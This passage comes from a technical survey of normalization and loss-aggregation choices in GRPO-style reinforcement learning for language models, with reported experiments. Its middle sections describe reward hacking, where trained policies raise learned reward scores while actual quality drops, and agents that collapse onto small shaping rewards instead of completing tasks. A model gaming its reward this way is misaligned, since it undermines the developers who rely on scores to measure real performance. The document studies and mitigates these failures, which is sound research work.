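The formula predicts shorter wrong answers, but the experiment changed both the length term and the division by σ. Dividing by σ scales all the advantages in a group equally, so it can't favor a long response over a short one to the same prompt. It does give more weight to very hard and very easy prompts, though, which could affect length if hard prompts get longer responses. The length term is therefore the more likely cause of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The 43.3% that Liu and colleagues report on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't isolate it either, because their recipe also included a particular prompt template and choice of training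 questions.

Liu and colleagues' survey of open-source code may have mattered more in practice. PPO's objective, as they write it, sums over the tokens of a response, but all five PPO implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by the response's length. A comparison of one of these implementations with GRPO may therefore involve the same length bias on both sides. Such code existed before GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. The fix is to replace the token count in the denominator with a constant.

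The bias causes a different problem in tasks where good answers are long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. A response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Averaging the loss over each response then gives each token of the longer response about a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one. Early in training, short responses are also more likely to have a positive advantage, so the policy learns to list fewer objects. *Falcon Perception-HD* uses this argument to justify dividing the loss by a constant.

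Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that response length changes very differently under different algorithms. A rising length curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning better. The paper also proposes a loss meant to remove the length bias.

### Long responses make the gradient noisier

The main objection to a constant divisor is noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher gradient variance in exchange for less bias. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose method was first released as ΔL Normalization, explains that a longer response adds up more token gradients, so its total gradient is noisier. In its experiment with 128 responses sampled from Qwen2.5-7B for one mathematics question, the squared deviations from the average gradient grew roughly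 in proportion to length.

Suppose a group has two responses, with 100 and 900 tokens, and each token adds V to the variance of its response's gradient. Weighting both gradients by one half gives a variance of (100V + 900V)/4 = 250V. Weights in inverse proportion to length are 0.9 and 0.1, and they reduce the variance to 0.81 × 100V + 0.01 × 900V = 90V. If both gradients estimated the same quantity and their lengths carried no information, the inverse-length weights would be better.

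VL Norm gives response i the weight

xᵢ = (1/M) · Tᵢ^(−α) / Σ Tⱼ^(−α)

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 it is the constant divisor, and at α = 1 it minimizes the variance under these assumptions. He and colleagues call it unbiased for every α, because the weights always add up to 1/M and each response's gradient has the right expectation. But this treats the lengths as fixed numbers. In training, Tᵢ and gᵢ come from the same response, so the average of their product isn't the product of their averages.

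At α = 1, the relative weights within a group are the same as GRPO's. In the example with four responses, a token of the short wrong answer still gets ten times the penalty of a token of the long one. VL Norm only multiplies GRPO's update for each group by the harmonic mean of the group's response lengths, divided by M. This stops prompts with long responses from getting less weight and stops the update from shrinking as responses grow during training, but it doesn't change the response-level bias.

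The experiments in *VL Norm* are more useful than its proof because they include a version of Dr. GRPO that keeps the division by σ. He et al. trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value. Each batch had 128 prompts, with ten responses per prompt. The table gives the average accuracy over eight attempts, in percent, and "long" marks runs with a response limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072.

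| Divisor of the loss | Divides by σ | CountDown 3B | CountDown 3B, long | CountDown 7B | Math 3B | Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | yes | 81.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| All tokens (DAPO) | yes | 80.0 | 84.1 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Constant | yes | 78.1 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | no | 75.5 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| VL Norm | yes | 84.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 59.2 |

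The first and third rows differ only in the length term. On CountDown, dividing by each response's own length scored 3.0 to 5.5 points higher than dividing by the constant. On mathematics the gap was small, 0.7 points in one direction and 0.3 in the other. Going from the third row to the fourth also drops σ, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in one setting, raised it by 1.9 in another and hardly changed it in the other three.

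He and colleagues attribute the CountDown result to responses that often ran past the length limit and dominated the gradient. With both DAPO's rule and the constant, the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its responses are, typically jumped suddenly during training, often with a drop in accuracy. They saw no such difference on mathematics. The accuracies are for the checkpoint in each run that scored best on the test problems, and they have no error bars, so gaps of a point or less don't mean much.

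VL Norm's lead also depends partly on α, which was 1 for CountDown and 0.75 for mathematics. With α = 1 throughout, it beat GRPO's rule at one model size on each task, by 3.6 points on CountDown and 1.7 on mathematics, and trailed at the other size by 0.6 and 0.3. On CountDown, DAPO with VL Norm took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO alone had at step 1,000. The combination scored 91.3%, compared with 84.7% for VL Norm alone. He et al. attribute the 6.6-point difference to DAPO's replacement of silent groups, so in this setting that replacement helped more than the change from GRPO's length rule to VL Norm.

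λ-GRPO replaces a hand-picked rule with a learnable parameter λ that controls how much weight tokens get. The idea avoids a search over settings, but it matters what λ learns from. Before the policy has moved, every probability ratio is 1, and the value of the GRPO objective is just a weighted sum of the advantages. If λ were trained to raise that value, it could do so by giving more weight to whichever lengths happen to go with correct answers, without making the policy any better.

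### Balancing the tokens of correct and wrong answers

*Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to averaging over all tokens. Suppose half of the responses in a group are correct and average 500 tokens, while the wrong ones average 1,500. If correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, three quarters of the token terms are negative. The balance between positive and negative terms therefore depends on how long the correct and wrong responses are, which Zeng and colleagues call sign-length coupling.

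With a constant divisor, the expected update is still the gradient of the expected reward. A surplus of negative terms cancels over many samples, though not in any single group, so the coupling is better described as noise from a poor baseline than as a bias.

The cancellation fails if the code selects responses by length. GFPO, for example, trains only on the shortest responses in each group. If the wrong ones among these contain more tokens than the correct ones, the average token has a negative advantage, and the update pushes the policy away from short responses in general. *QLPO* (2026) reports this effect in its own GFPO runs, where responses became longer even though GFPO is meant to shorten them.

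The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, Balanced Aggregation, averages the token terms of the correct and wrong responses separately. It then combines the two averages with weights k/G and (G − k)/G, where k is the number of correct responses. For 0/1 rewards and advantages divided by σ, the positive weight is

(k/G) · √((G − k)/k) = √(k(G − k))/G = σ

and the negative one is −σ. If the correct responses have N₊ tokens in total and the wrong ones N₋, each correct token gets σ/N₊ and each wrong token gets −σ/N₋.

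These weights have a simpler interpretation. Go back to the undivided rewards of 0 and 1 and subtract their length-weighted mean, b = N₊/(N₊ + N₋). The advantages are then

1 − b = N₋/(N₊ + N₋) and −b = −N₊/(N₊ + N₋)

Their ratio equals the ratio of σ/N₊ to −σ/N₋. Balanced Aggregation is therefore equivalent, up to one scale factor per group, to using a constant divisor with a length-weighted baseline. In the example with 500 and 1,500 tokens, the baseline is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. The length-weighted baseline is the easily computed approximation to the variance-minimizing baseline described earlier, so it could plausibly reduce noise.

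Balanced Aggregation also has a good theoretical property that the paper's argument doesn't bring out. Schwab proves that, for 0/1 rewards, the expected update points along the gradient of the success rate if the length weights are constant among correct answers and constant among wrong ones. Balanced Aggregation approaches such weights on each prompt in large groups, but not in small ones. With one correct and one wrong response, for example, it is identical to GRPO's rule.

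Zeng and colleagues compared the three rules with everything else held fixed, including σ and clipping. They trained on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the average percent accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the last step.

| Model and training set | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Balanced Aggregation |
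|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The peaks are within 1.4 points of each other in every row, and each rule has the highest peak at least once. The rules differ most clearly at the end of the Qwen3-1.7B runs, where averaging over all tokens finished about 5 points below its peak and Balanced Aggregation a little over 2 points below. Zeng and colleagues write that their method consistently improves stability and final performance. It finished first in three of the four settings, but two of those leads were only 0.3 points, and the table has no error bars.

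The earlier results suggest that subtracting the length-weighted mean reward of the other responses in the group, and dividing the loss by a constant, gives the lower noise without the small-group bias. The expected gradient is then exact, as with RLOO. Schwab notes that the company Cognition uses a length-weighted reward baseline to reduce variance in its SWE-2 model.

### Can an update be both unbiased and length-invariant?

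Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, argue that correcting the loss is the wrong approach because responses of different lengths aren't comparable. They propose training on pairs of responses of equal length, so that all three rules agree within a pair. But if the pairs are formed by matching responses on their natural length, the model never learns that one length works better than another. If 100-token attempts at a problem always fail and 1,000-token attempts often succeed, no equal-length pair contains that information.

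Their later paper, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (July 2026), makes the stronger claim in its title. According to Schwab, it studies when a correct gradient is compatible with neutrality toward length for different policy classes, and its results depend on explicit assumptions about what a policy class can represent, known as realizability assumptions.

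Even in a small example, an update cannot be both unbiased and length-invariant, if length-invariant means that the token weights of each response add up to the same total regardless of length. Suppose each response's gradient has a weight w(T) that depends only on its length T in tokens, and a prompt has two wrong answers with 100 and 1,000 tokens. If the policy can set every response's probability freely, the gradient of the success rate treats both wrong answers alike, so an unbiased update needs w(100) = w(1,000). Length-invariance needs w(T)·T to be constant, so w(100) has to be ten times w(1,000).

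The conflict in this example disappears if answers with the same reward have the same length. It also disappears if "length-invariant" only means that the correct and wrong sides of a group have equal total weight, since a length-weighted baseline achieves that with a constant divisor. The conflict also depends on how flexible the policy is. If the policy has a single parameter, an update can only raise or lower it, so many different weights give an update in the right direction.

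A biased update can raise the success rate even where the conflict is real. Schwab works through a case where it doesn't, a prompt with three possible outcomes. A wrong answer takes 100 steps and has probability 0.1, a short correct answer takes one step and has probability 0.1, and a long correct answer takes 100 steps and has probability 0.8. Dividing by length gives the short correct answer 100 times the weight of each of the others. The expected update changes the outcomes' log-odds parameters by −0.0019, +0.0090 and −0.0071, in that order. The long correct answer's parameter falls further than the wrong answer's, so the wrong answer gains probability and the success rate drops.

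With these probabilities, this reversal requires the other two answers to be at least 33 times as long as the short correct one. Schwab also checked a grid of 1,176 policies for the same three outcomes. None had a reversal when the length ratio was 10, and 13% did when it was 100. The grid doesn't measure how common reversals are in language models, but it shows that VL Norm can't be unbiased at α = 1. In large groups, VL Norm's expected update on a single prompt is proportional to the length-divided update, so it would also lower the success rate in this example.

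An update that starts in the wrong direction can still train well. In a second experiment, Schwab built a small branching task with paths of very different lengths and ran 32 seeds per method. The initial success score was 0.855. After 512 samples, it had risen by 0.021 without length division and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 samples, the length-divided runs were ahead, at 0.971 compared with 0.955. Step size could explain part of that lead, because doubling the learning rate brought the runs without length division to 0.972. However, the same change brought the length-divided runs to 0.982.

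## Small score differences in learned and combined rewards

With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group standard deviation σ multiplies the centered rewards by at most about 3 in a group of eight that contains both rewards, because σ is at least 0.33. Graded scores have no such limit, because the scores in a group can be arbitrarily close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* gives the example of a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, but both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

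### When the differences are mostly error

Treating the two groups equally is harmful mainly because the scores contain error. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality varies within the group with a standard deviation of 0.4, the error makes up 1.5% of the variance in scores. Later in training, responses to the same prompt often become more alike. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.02, the error makes up 86%. Dividing by σ keeps the advantages at the same overall size, even though they now consist mostly of error. Without the division, they would shrink to about 13% of their earlier size.

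The harm this does depends on whether the error repeats. When a language model acts as a judge and samples its verdicts, its errors are partly new each time. The new part averages out over many steps, so it mainly slows training. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its error repeats, and the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* measures how consistent scores are when the same responses are scored repeatedly. The study took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and scored every group ten times. With scores from a language model alone, the sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that check explicit constraints, such as word counts, lowered this to 11.8%. Dividing by σ makes the mistaken updates larger in groups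 with similar scores, though it doesn't cause the flips.

### What scaling can do about reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Centering and scaling can't correct a reward model that prefers the worse of two responses, because

Aᵢ − Aⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/σ

and σ is positive. The response with the higher score always gets the higher advantage, whatever the baseline and the divisor. The divisor only affects how hard the policy pursues that preference, compared with the preferences on other prompts and with the KL penalty.

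When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, dividing by σ also changes the penalty's effective weight. In the example with three rewards, the penalty is effectively ten times weaker for the group whose scores are nearly equal.

Reward hacking can happen even without dividing by the standard deviation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean, as their main baseline. In place of human preferences, they used a larger "gold" model to label the data for a smaller reward model and, after training, to compare the policy's responses with reference responses. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, Dr. GRPO lowered the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 37.8% to 26.9%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 47.9% to 42.3%. When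 they trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, the smaller reward model's scores kept rising after the gold model's scores had begun to fall.

### Illusory advantages in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking in image generation to "illusory advantage". Reward models often give similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and dividing by a small σ turns the tiny gaps into large advantages. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

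They also derive that the gradient's length is proportional to 1/σ. The derivation holds the centered rewards fixed while σ changes, but they shrink along with σ. A group with nearly equal scores therefore gets an update of the usual size, based on less information.

Their remedy is to replace scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for an image is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins:

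wᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) × (number of the other G − 1 images that image i beats)

The code then centers the win rates and divides by their standard deviation as usual. The table gives scores on UniGenBench, the authors' own benchmark, and GenEval, an earlier one. Both test how well an image matches its prompt.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
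| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates changes only how training uses the reward model. This raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points over training on the raw scores. The total gain was 5.84 points, so most of it came from the pairwise judge. Wang, Li and colleagues still call the change to relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because training on the converted scores also produced much less of the dark style in their example images.

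Even if that is right, it doesn't support their explanation. With eight images and no ties, the win rates computed from scores are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their standard deviation is therefore 0.33, and the top image gets an advantage of +1.53 whether it leads by half a point or by a thousandth. Win rates still turn tiny gaps into full-size advantages, though they do prevent a single outlying score from producing an advantage as large as 2.65. A run that used the original scores without dividing by the standard deviation would test the explanation directly.

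Win rates also depend on the other responses in the group, which can make an ordinary baseline wrong, as in the example of a diversity bonus earlier. Here the problem disappears. Every comparison has one winner, so the win rates add up to G/2 and their mean is always ½. Putting them into the corrected advantage from *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives

A_k = (1 − α)(w_k − ½)

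The parameter α sets how much credit a response gets for its effect on the others' rewards. Changing α only changes the scale of the update, except at α = 1, where the update follows the gradient of the group's total reward. That total is constant, so the update is zero.

The main drawback of win rates is the number of comparisons. With eight images per prompt, they need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and scoring time per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds. With 16 images, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds. The method was fairly robust to a noisy judge. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92.

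### Small shaping rewards in groups that all fail

Developers often add a small shaping reward, for partial progress or good form, to a large reward for success. The shaping reward is meant to break ties without competing with success. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ can defeat this purpose. When every attempt in a group fails, only the shaping reward differs, and the division can make its small differences as large as those between success and failure in other groups.

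Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters acting as agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted its next observation and got a reward for any improvement in its prediction score:

λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with Φ between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1

Over a whole attempt these rewards add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. But write sᵢ for the total change in Φ during attempt i. If all the attempts in a group fail, and no other reward differs between them, the normalized advantage is

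(λsᵢ − λs̄)/(λσ_s) = (sᵢ − s̄)/σ_s

so λ cancels. Making the shaping reward ten times smaller has no effect on the update. Such groups are common when success is rare. With a success rate of 5% and four attempts per task, 81% of groups contain only failures.

Wang tested values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for λ, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Eleven runs collapsed in total. These included every run that kept both the prediction reward and the division without another safeguard, except in a synthetic environment, where training stalled instead. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks. Removing only the division restored success to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward, but no version of that reward measurably beat its own baseline.

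The advantages in these runs reached 7 to 9, although with four attempts they normally can't exceed 1.73. The code had computed σ over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the limit to about 14. Pooling the steps is also why the bound on the total didn't help, since σ then depends on the step-by-step changes in the prediction score, which can keep fluctuating even when they add up to very little.

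Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found that shaping can also disable DAPO's filter for silent groups, whose rewards are all equal. In the verl training library, a setting determines which number the filter compares, and DAPO's own recipe uses correctness. Yu used the reward

R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1)

with length in characters, and compared filtering on correctness with filtering on this combined score. Wrong answers of different lengths have different scores, so a group of failures no longer counts as silent. Dividing by σ then gives the shortest wrong answer a large positive advantage.

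The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models for 40 steps with five responses per prompt. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Divides by σ | No filter | Filter on combined score | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | yes | 8.0 | 4.0 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | no | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.8 |
| MATH, 7B | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| MATH, 7B | no | 67.5 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

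Accuracy before training was about 71.5% on GSM8K and 52% on MATH. The top row averages four runs and the others are single runs, but the gaps are far too large to come from seed noise. When accuracy collapsed, responses shrank to a few tokens. In a typical group of failures, the combined scores ran from −0.30 to −0.05. This gives advantages of up to about 1.4 with the division and 0.12 without it. A mixed group has advantages of about 0.7 without the division, so the difference between right and wrong answers dominates again.

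Another test used verl's DAPO trainer, which replaces the discarded groups. When the trainer filtered groups by the combined score, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%, and it never generated a second batch of responses. When it filtered by correctness, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%, and it needed a second batch in 29 of the 40 steps.

Yu attributes the collapse to groups of failures, but filtering on correctness also removes groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, the division rewards the shortest answer at full strength, which could gradually weaken the reasoning that makes answers correct. Filtering out each kind of group separately would show which contributes more to the collapse.

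The effect also depends on what the shaping reward favors. Shaping rewards that favored longer or correctly formatted wrong answers, tested in one run each, caused no collapse. A model can make its wrong answers longer or better formatted without losing the ability to answer, whereas a response of one or two tokens leaves no room to work out the problem.

In both studies, the combined reward correctly ranked every success above every failure. The policies collapsed because the division gave too much weight to groups with no successes. Dropping the division was therefore enough to prevent collapse in these studies, but it didn't protect the policies in Ono and colleagues' experiments, where the reward model's ranking was wrong.

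### Normalizing a sum or each reward separately

When a response has several rewards, the simplest method is to add them and normalize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that this blurs distinct results. If two responses each have two 0/1 rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Satisfying both criteria therefore earns no more than satisfying one. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

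A = Σ w_k (r_k − r̄_k)/σ_k, summed over the rewards k

where w_k is the weight of reward k. It then normalizes these sums over the batch. A response that beats its partner on both criteria now gets twice the advantage of one that beats it on a single criterion.

Dropping the division by σ also fixes this example, since the advantages become ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues answer that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages than either alternative. But this count is a poor measure, because if the goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards, two responses with equal sums should get equal advantages.

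One example meant to show that GDPO finds nonzero advantages is also wrong. Three responses each have a total reward of 1, with one criterion giving 1, 1, 0 and the other 0, 0, 1. The criteria have the same standard deviation and opposite deviations from their means, so with equal weights their contributions cancel and every advantage is still zero.

Normalizing each reward separately changes the rewards' relative weights. Within a group, reward k's effective weight is w_k/σ_k, which grows as the responses become more alike on that criterion. Unlike centering or scaling a single reward, this can reverse the ranking of responses. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and seven of eight have the right format, with a weight of 1.25 for correctness and 1 for format. A correct response with the wrong format totals 1.25, and an incorrect response with the right format totals 1. After GDPO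 normalizes each reward, their totals are −1.40 and −0.87, so the incorrect response ranks higher.

The main argument for GDPO is that a plain sum also weights rewards implicitly. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes training a model to turn music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum whatever its intended weight. In the tool-calling experiment in *GDPO*, for example, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO did. GRPO without the division matched GDPO on correctness but failed to converge on format. Raising the format reward's weight in the plain sum might have closed that gap, so comparing GDPO with a reweighted sum would be a fairer test of the normalization.

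On mathematics problems with a limit on response length, GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3 points higher than GRPO's for one model and up to 2.3 points higher for another. Leaving out the final batch normalization sometimes caused training to fail. Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that adjusting the reward weights alone often didn't stop a model from concentrating on the easiest reward. It worked better to give the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold, for instance rewarding a short answer only if it was correct.

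GDPO can make small score differences a bigger problem because it normalizes each reward separately, which can amplify them. When rewards are simply added, a 0.01 variation in a learned score has little effect compared with the difference between a correct and a wrong answer. GDPO gives the learned score and the correctness reward equal influence before weighting. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, criticizes GDPO for treating safety as one of five normalized rewards. If safety is scored 0 or 1 and only one of ten responses is unsafe, that response gets −3 for safety. It would still have a positive total if it got +1 on each of the other four rewards.

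In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply a soft score only to correct answers. They trained models on 20,000 mathematics problems and had a language model score each solution 0, 0.5 or 1 against a rubric. When they used this score as the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 44.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, in the first 300 steps. Responses then grew longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the rubric score approached its maximum.

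PAPO normalizes correctness over the whole group and adds the rubric score, normalized over the correct responses only. A wrong answer gains nothing from a good rubric score, and a group in which every answer is correct still gives a gradient. Accuracy peaked at 51.3% with PAPO, 46.3% with correctness alone and 46.7% with the product of the two scores. The product contains much the same information as PAPO, so how the scores are combined seems to matter. PAPO also outperformed the method it modified in 28 of 30 comparisons across models and benchmarks.

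The separate normalization still amplifies small rubric differences. Suppose 12 of 16 answers in a group are correct, and 11 of those score 1 on the rubric while one scores 0.5. The flawed correct answer gets +0.58 for correctness and −3.32 for the rubric, or −2.74 in total, while each wrong answer gets −1.73. The update therefore pushes the policy away from a slightly flawed correct answer more strongly than from a wrong one. In groups of eight, the flawed answer's total is always slightly higher than a wrong answer's.

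### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies on the two groups from the start of this section, using the advantage of the best response in each group. The batch standard deviation is for a batch with equal numbers of each kind of group.

| Divisor | Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 | Rewards 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The larger of σ and 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
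| Batch standard deviation | 1.72 | 0.17 |

The best-supported remedy is to leave out the division by σ. In addition to the experiments with shaping rewards, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found faster improvement without σ, including on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. But that comparison was a single diagnostic run. The study also multiplied the centered rewards by 6, so the best responses in the two groups above would get 3.0 and 0.3. This means that informative groups gained weight while noisy ones lost it. The drawbacks of this remedy are that someone has to choose the multiplier or learning rate to suit the reward's scale, and that updates shrink as responses become more alike.

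A floor under σ keeps the usual scaling where scores differ clearly and limits it where they don't. To be useful, the floor has to be about as large as the typical error in the scores. PAPO's formula has this form, but its constant is there only for numerical stability. Many implementations add a constant to σ, but that doesn't serve as a floor either. In Wang's experiments it was 10⁻⁶, far too small to limit the shaping reward.

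For a judge that samples its verdicts, scoring the same responses repeatedly gives an estimate of that error. Repeated scoring shows no error for a reward model, so the error has to be estimated from how much separately trained reward models disagree with each other or with human ratings. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, a floor of up to 0.33 changes nothing, so adding one is safe. The support for a floor comes more from this arithmetic than from experiments, and a floor set too high hides real differences in quality.

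Dividing by the batch standard deviation works well as long as enough groups have clear differences in reward. If 99% of groups were like the one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, their best responses would get advantages of 0.87, and the best responses in the few groups with clear differences would get 8.7. If every group had such small differences, the best responses would be back at 1.22. The batch standard deviation therefore does little to keep small differences from being amplified early in agent training, when nearly every attempt may fail.

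Ono and colleagues take a different approach and adjust the advantages whose sign is least certain. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, which computes the score as w·h + b from a vector h of features of the response. With h̄ for the group's average features, the smallest change in w that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage has length

Δ = |A|/‖h − h̄‖

A response is fragile if its score is close to the group mean even though its features are far from the average. SignCert-PO replaces the advantage A with A(1 − d/Δ), where d is the size of error in w to guard against. It sets d to a chosen quantile of Δ over the batch. At a quantile of 0.4, the 40% most fragile responses have Δ below d, so their advantages change sign, while the other advantages shrink. This can change the ranking within a group, which centering and scaling cannot do.

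When Pythia 1B was trained to summarize, its win rate was 60.0% with SignCert-PO, compared with 21.0% with Dr. GRPO. On AlpacaFarm, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 48.6% with SignCert-PO, compared with 26.9% with Dr. GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 50.8%, compared with 42.3%. SignCert-PO didn't help the 1.5-billion-parameter model summarize. Its win rate there was 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for Dr. GRPO and 78.3% for a method that changes how the reward model is trained. SignCert-PO also failed to prevent the collapse when the KL weight was 0.001 instead of 0.01, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty.

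The method adds negligible computation because the features are already available from scoring. Choosing the quantile is harder. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, but ordinary training has no gold model. The method also needs access to the reward model's features and last layer, so in this form it can't be used with a checker or with a judge that only returns a verdict.

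## A worked batch, a choice of settings and the checks to run

To compare these schemes on the same scores, suppose a reward model scores four responses to each of three prompts. Prompt A's responses score 7, 5, 4 and 4, prompt B's score −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1, and prompt C's all score 1. The batch mean is 1 and the batch standard deviation is 3.34. The group standard deviation σ is 1.22 for A, 0.071 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting each group's mean leaves twelve centered scores with a standard deviation of 0.71.

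| Response | Score | Batch whitening | Minus group mean | Leave-one-out | Centered, divided by σ | Centered, divided by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best | 7 | +1.80 | +2.0 | +2.67 | +1.63 | +2.82 |
| A, second | 5 | +1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, other two | 4 | +0.90 | −1.0 | −1.33 | −0.82 | −1.41 |
| B, best | −2.9 | −1.17 | +0.1 | +0.13 | +1.41 | +0.14 |
| B, middle two | −3.0 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
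| B, worst | −3.1 | −1.23 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −1.41 | −0.14 |
| C, all four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with two prompts, batch whitening makes every response to A more probable and every response to B less probable.

Subtracting the group mean fixes this, which leaves the choice of divisor. Dividing by σ gives the best answers to A and B advantages of 1.63 and 1.41, while dividing by the batch standard deviation gives them 2.82 and 0.14. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 2 between A's top two responses predicts that people prefer the better one 88% of the time, while the gap of 0.1 in B predicts 52.5%. Dividing by the batch standard deviation preserves this difference between the prompts, which dividing by σ discards.

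The batch divisor does so only because A is in the batch. With B and C alone, the standard deviation of the centered scores would be 0.05, and B's best answer would get an advantage of 2.0.

The divisor also changes the effective weight of a KL penalty in the loss. With β = 0.05, dividing by each prompt's σ gives the penalty a weight of 0.061 on prompt A and 0.0035 on prompt B, in units of the raw score. The batch divisor gives it a weight of 0.035 on both prompts.

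### Which settings to choose

The right choice depends mainly on where the rewards come from and on how many responses each prompt gets.

| Situation | Choice | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, one response per prompt | Normalize scores with fixed constants from the initial policy, then subtract the KL penalty. Use a value function or the batch mean as the baseline, and whiten the advantages. | There is no group to average, and fixed constants keep the effective β steady. | Moderate. The effect on β follows from the formula, but the ablations used models of at most 7 billion parameters. |
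| Reward model, several responses per prompt | Use the leave-one-out baseline and one scale for all prompts, without σ. | The offset cancels, and large score gaps keep more weight than small ones. | Strong for the baseline. Moderate for leaving out σ, because few experiments test it directly on learned scores. |
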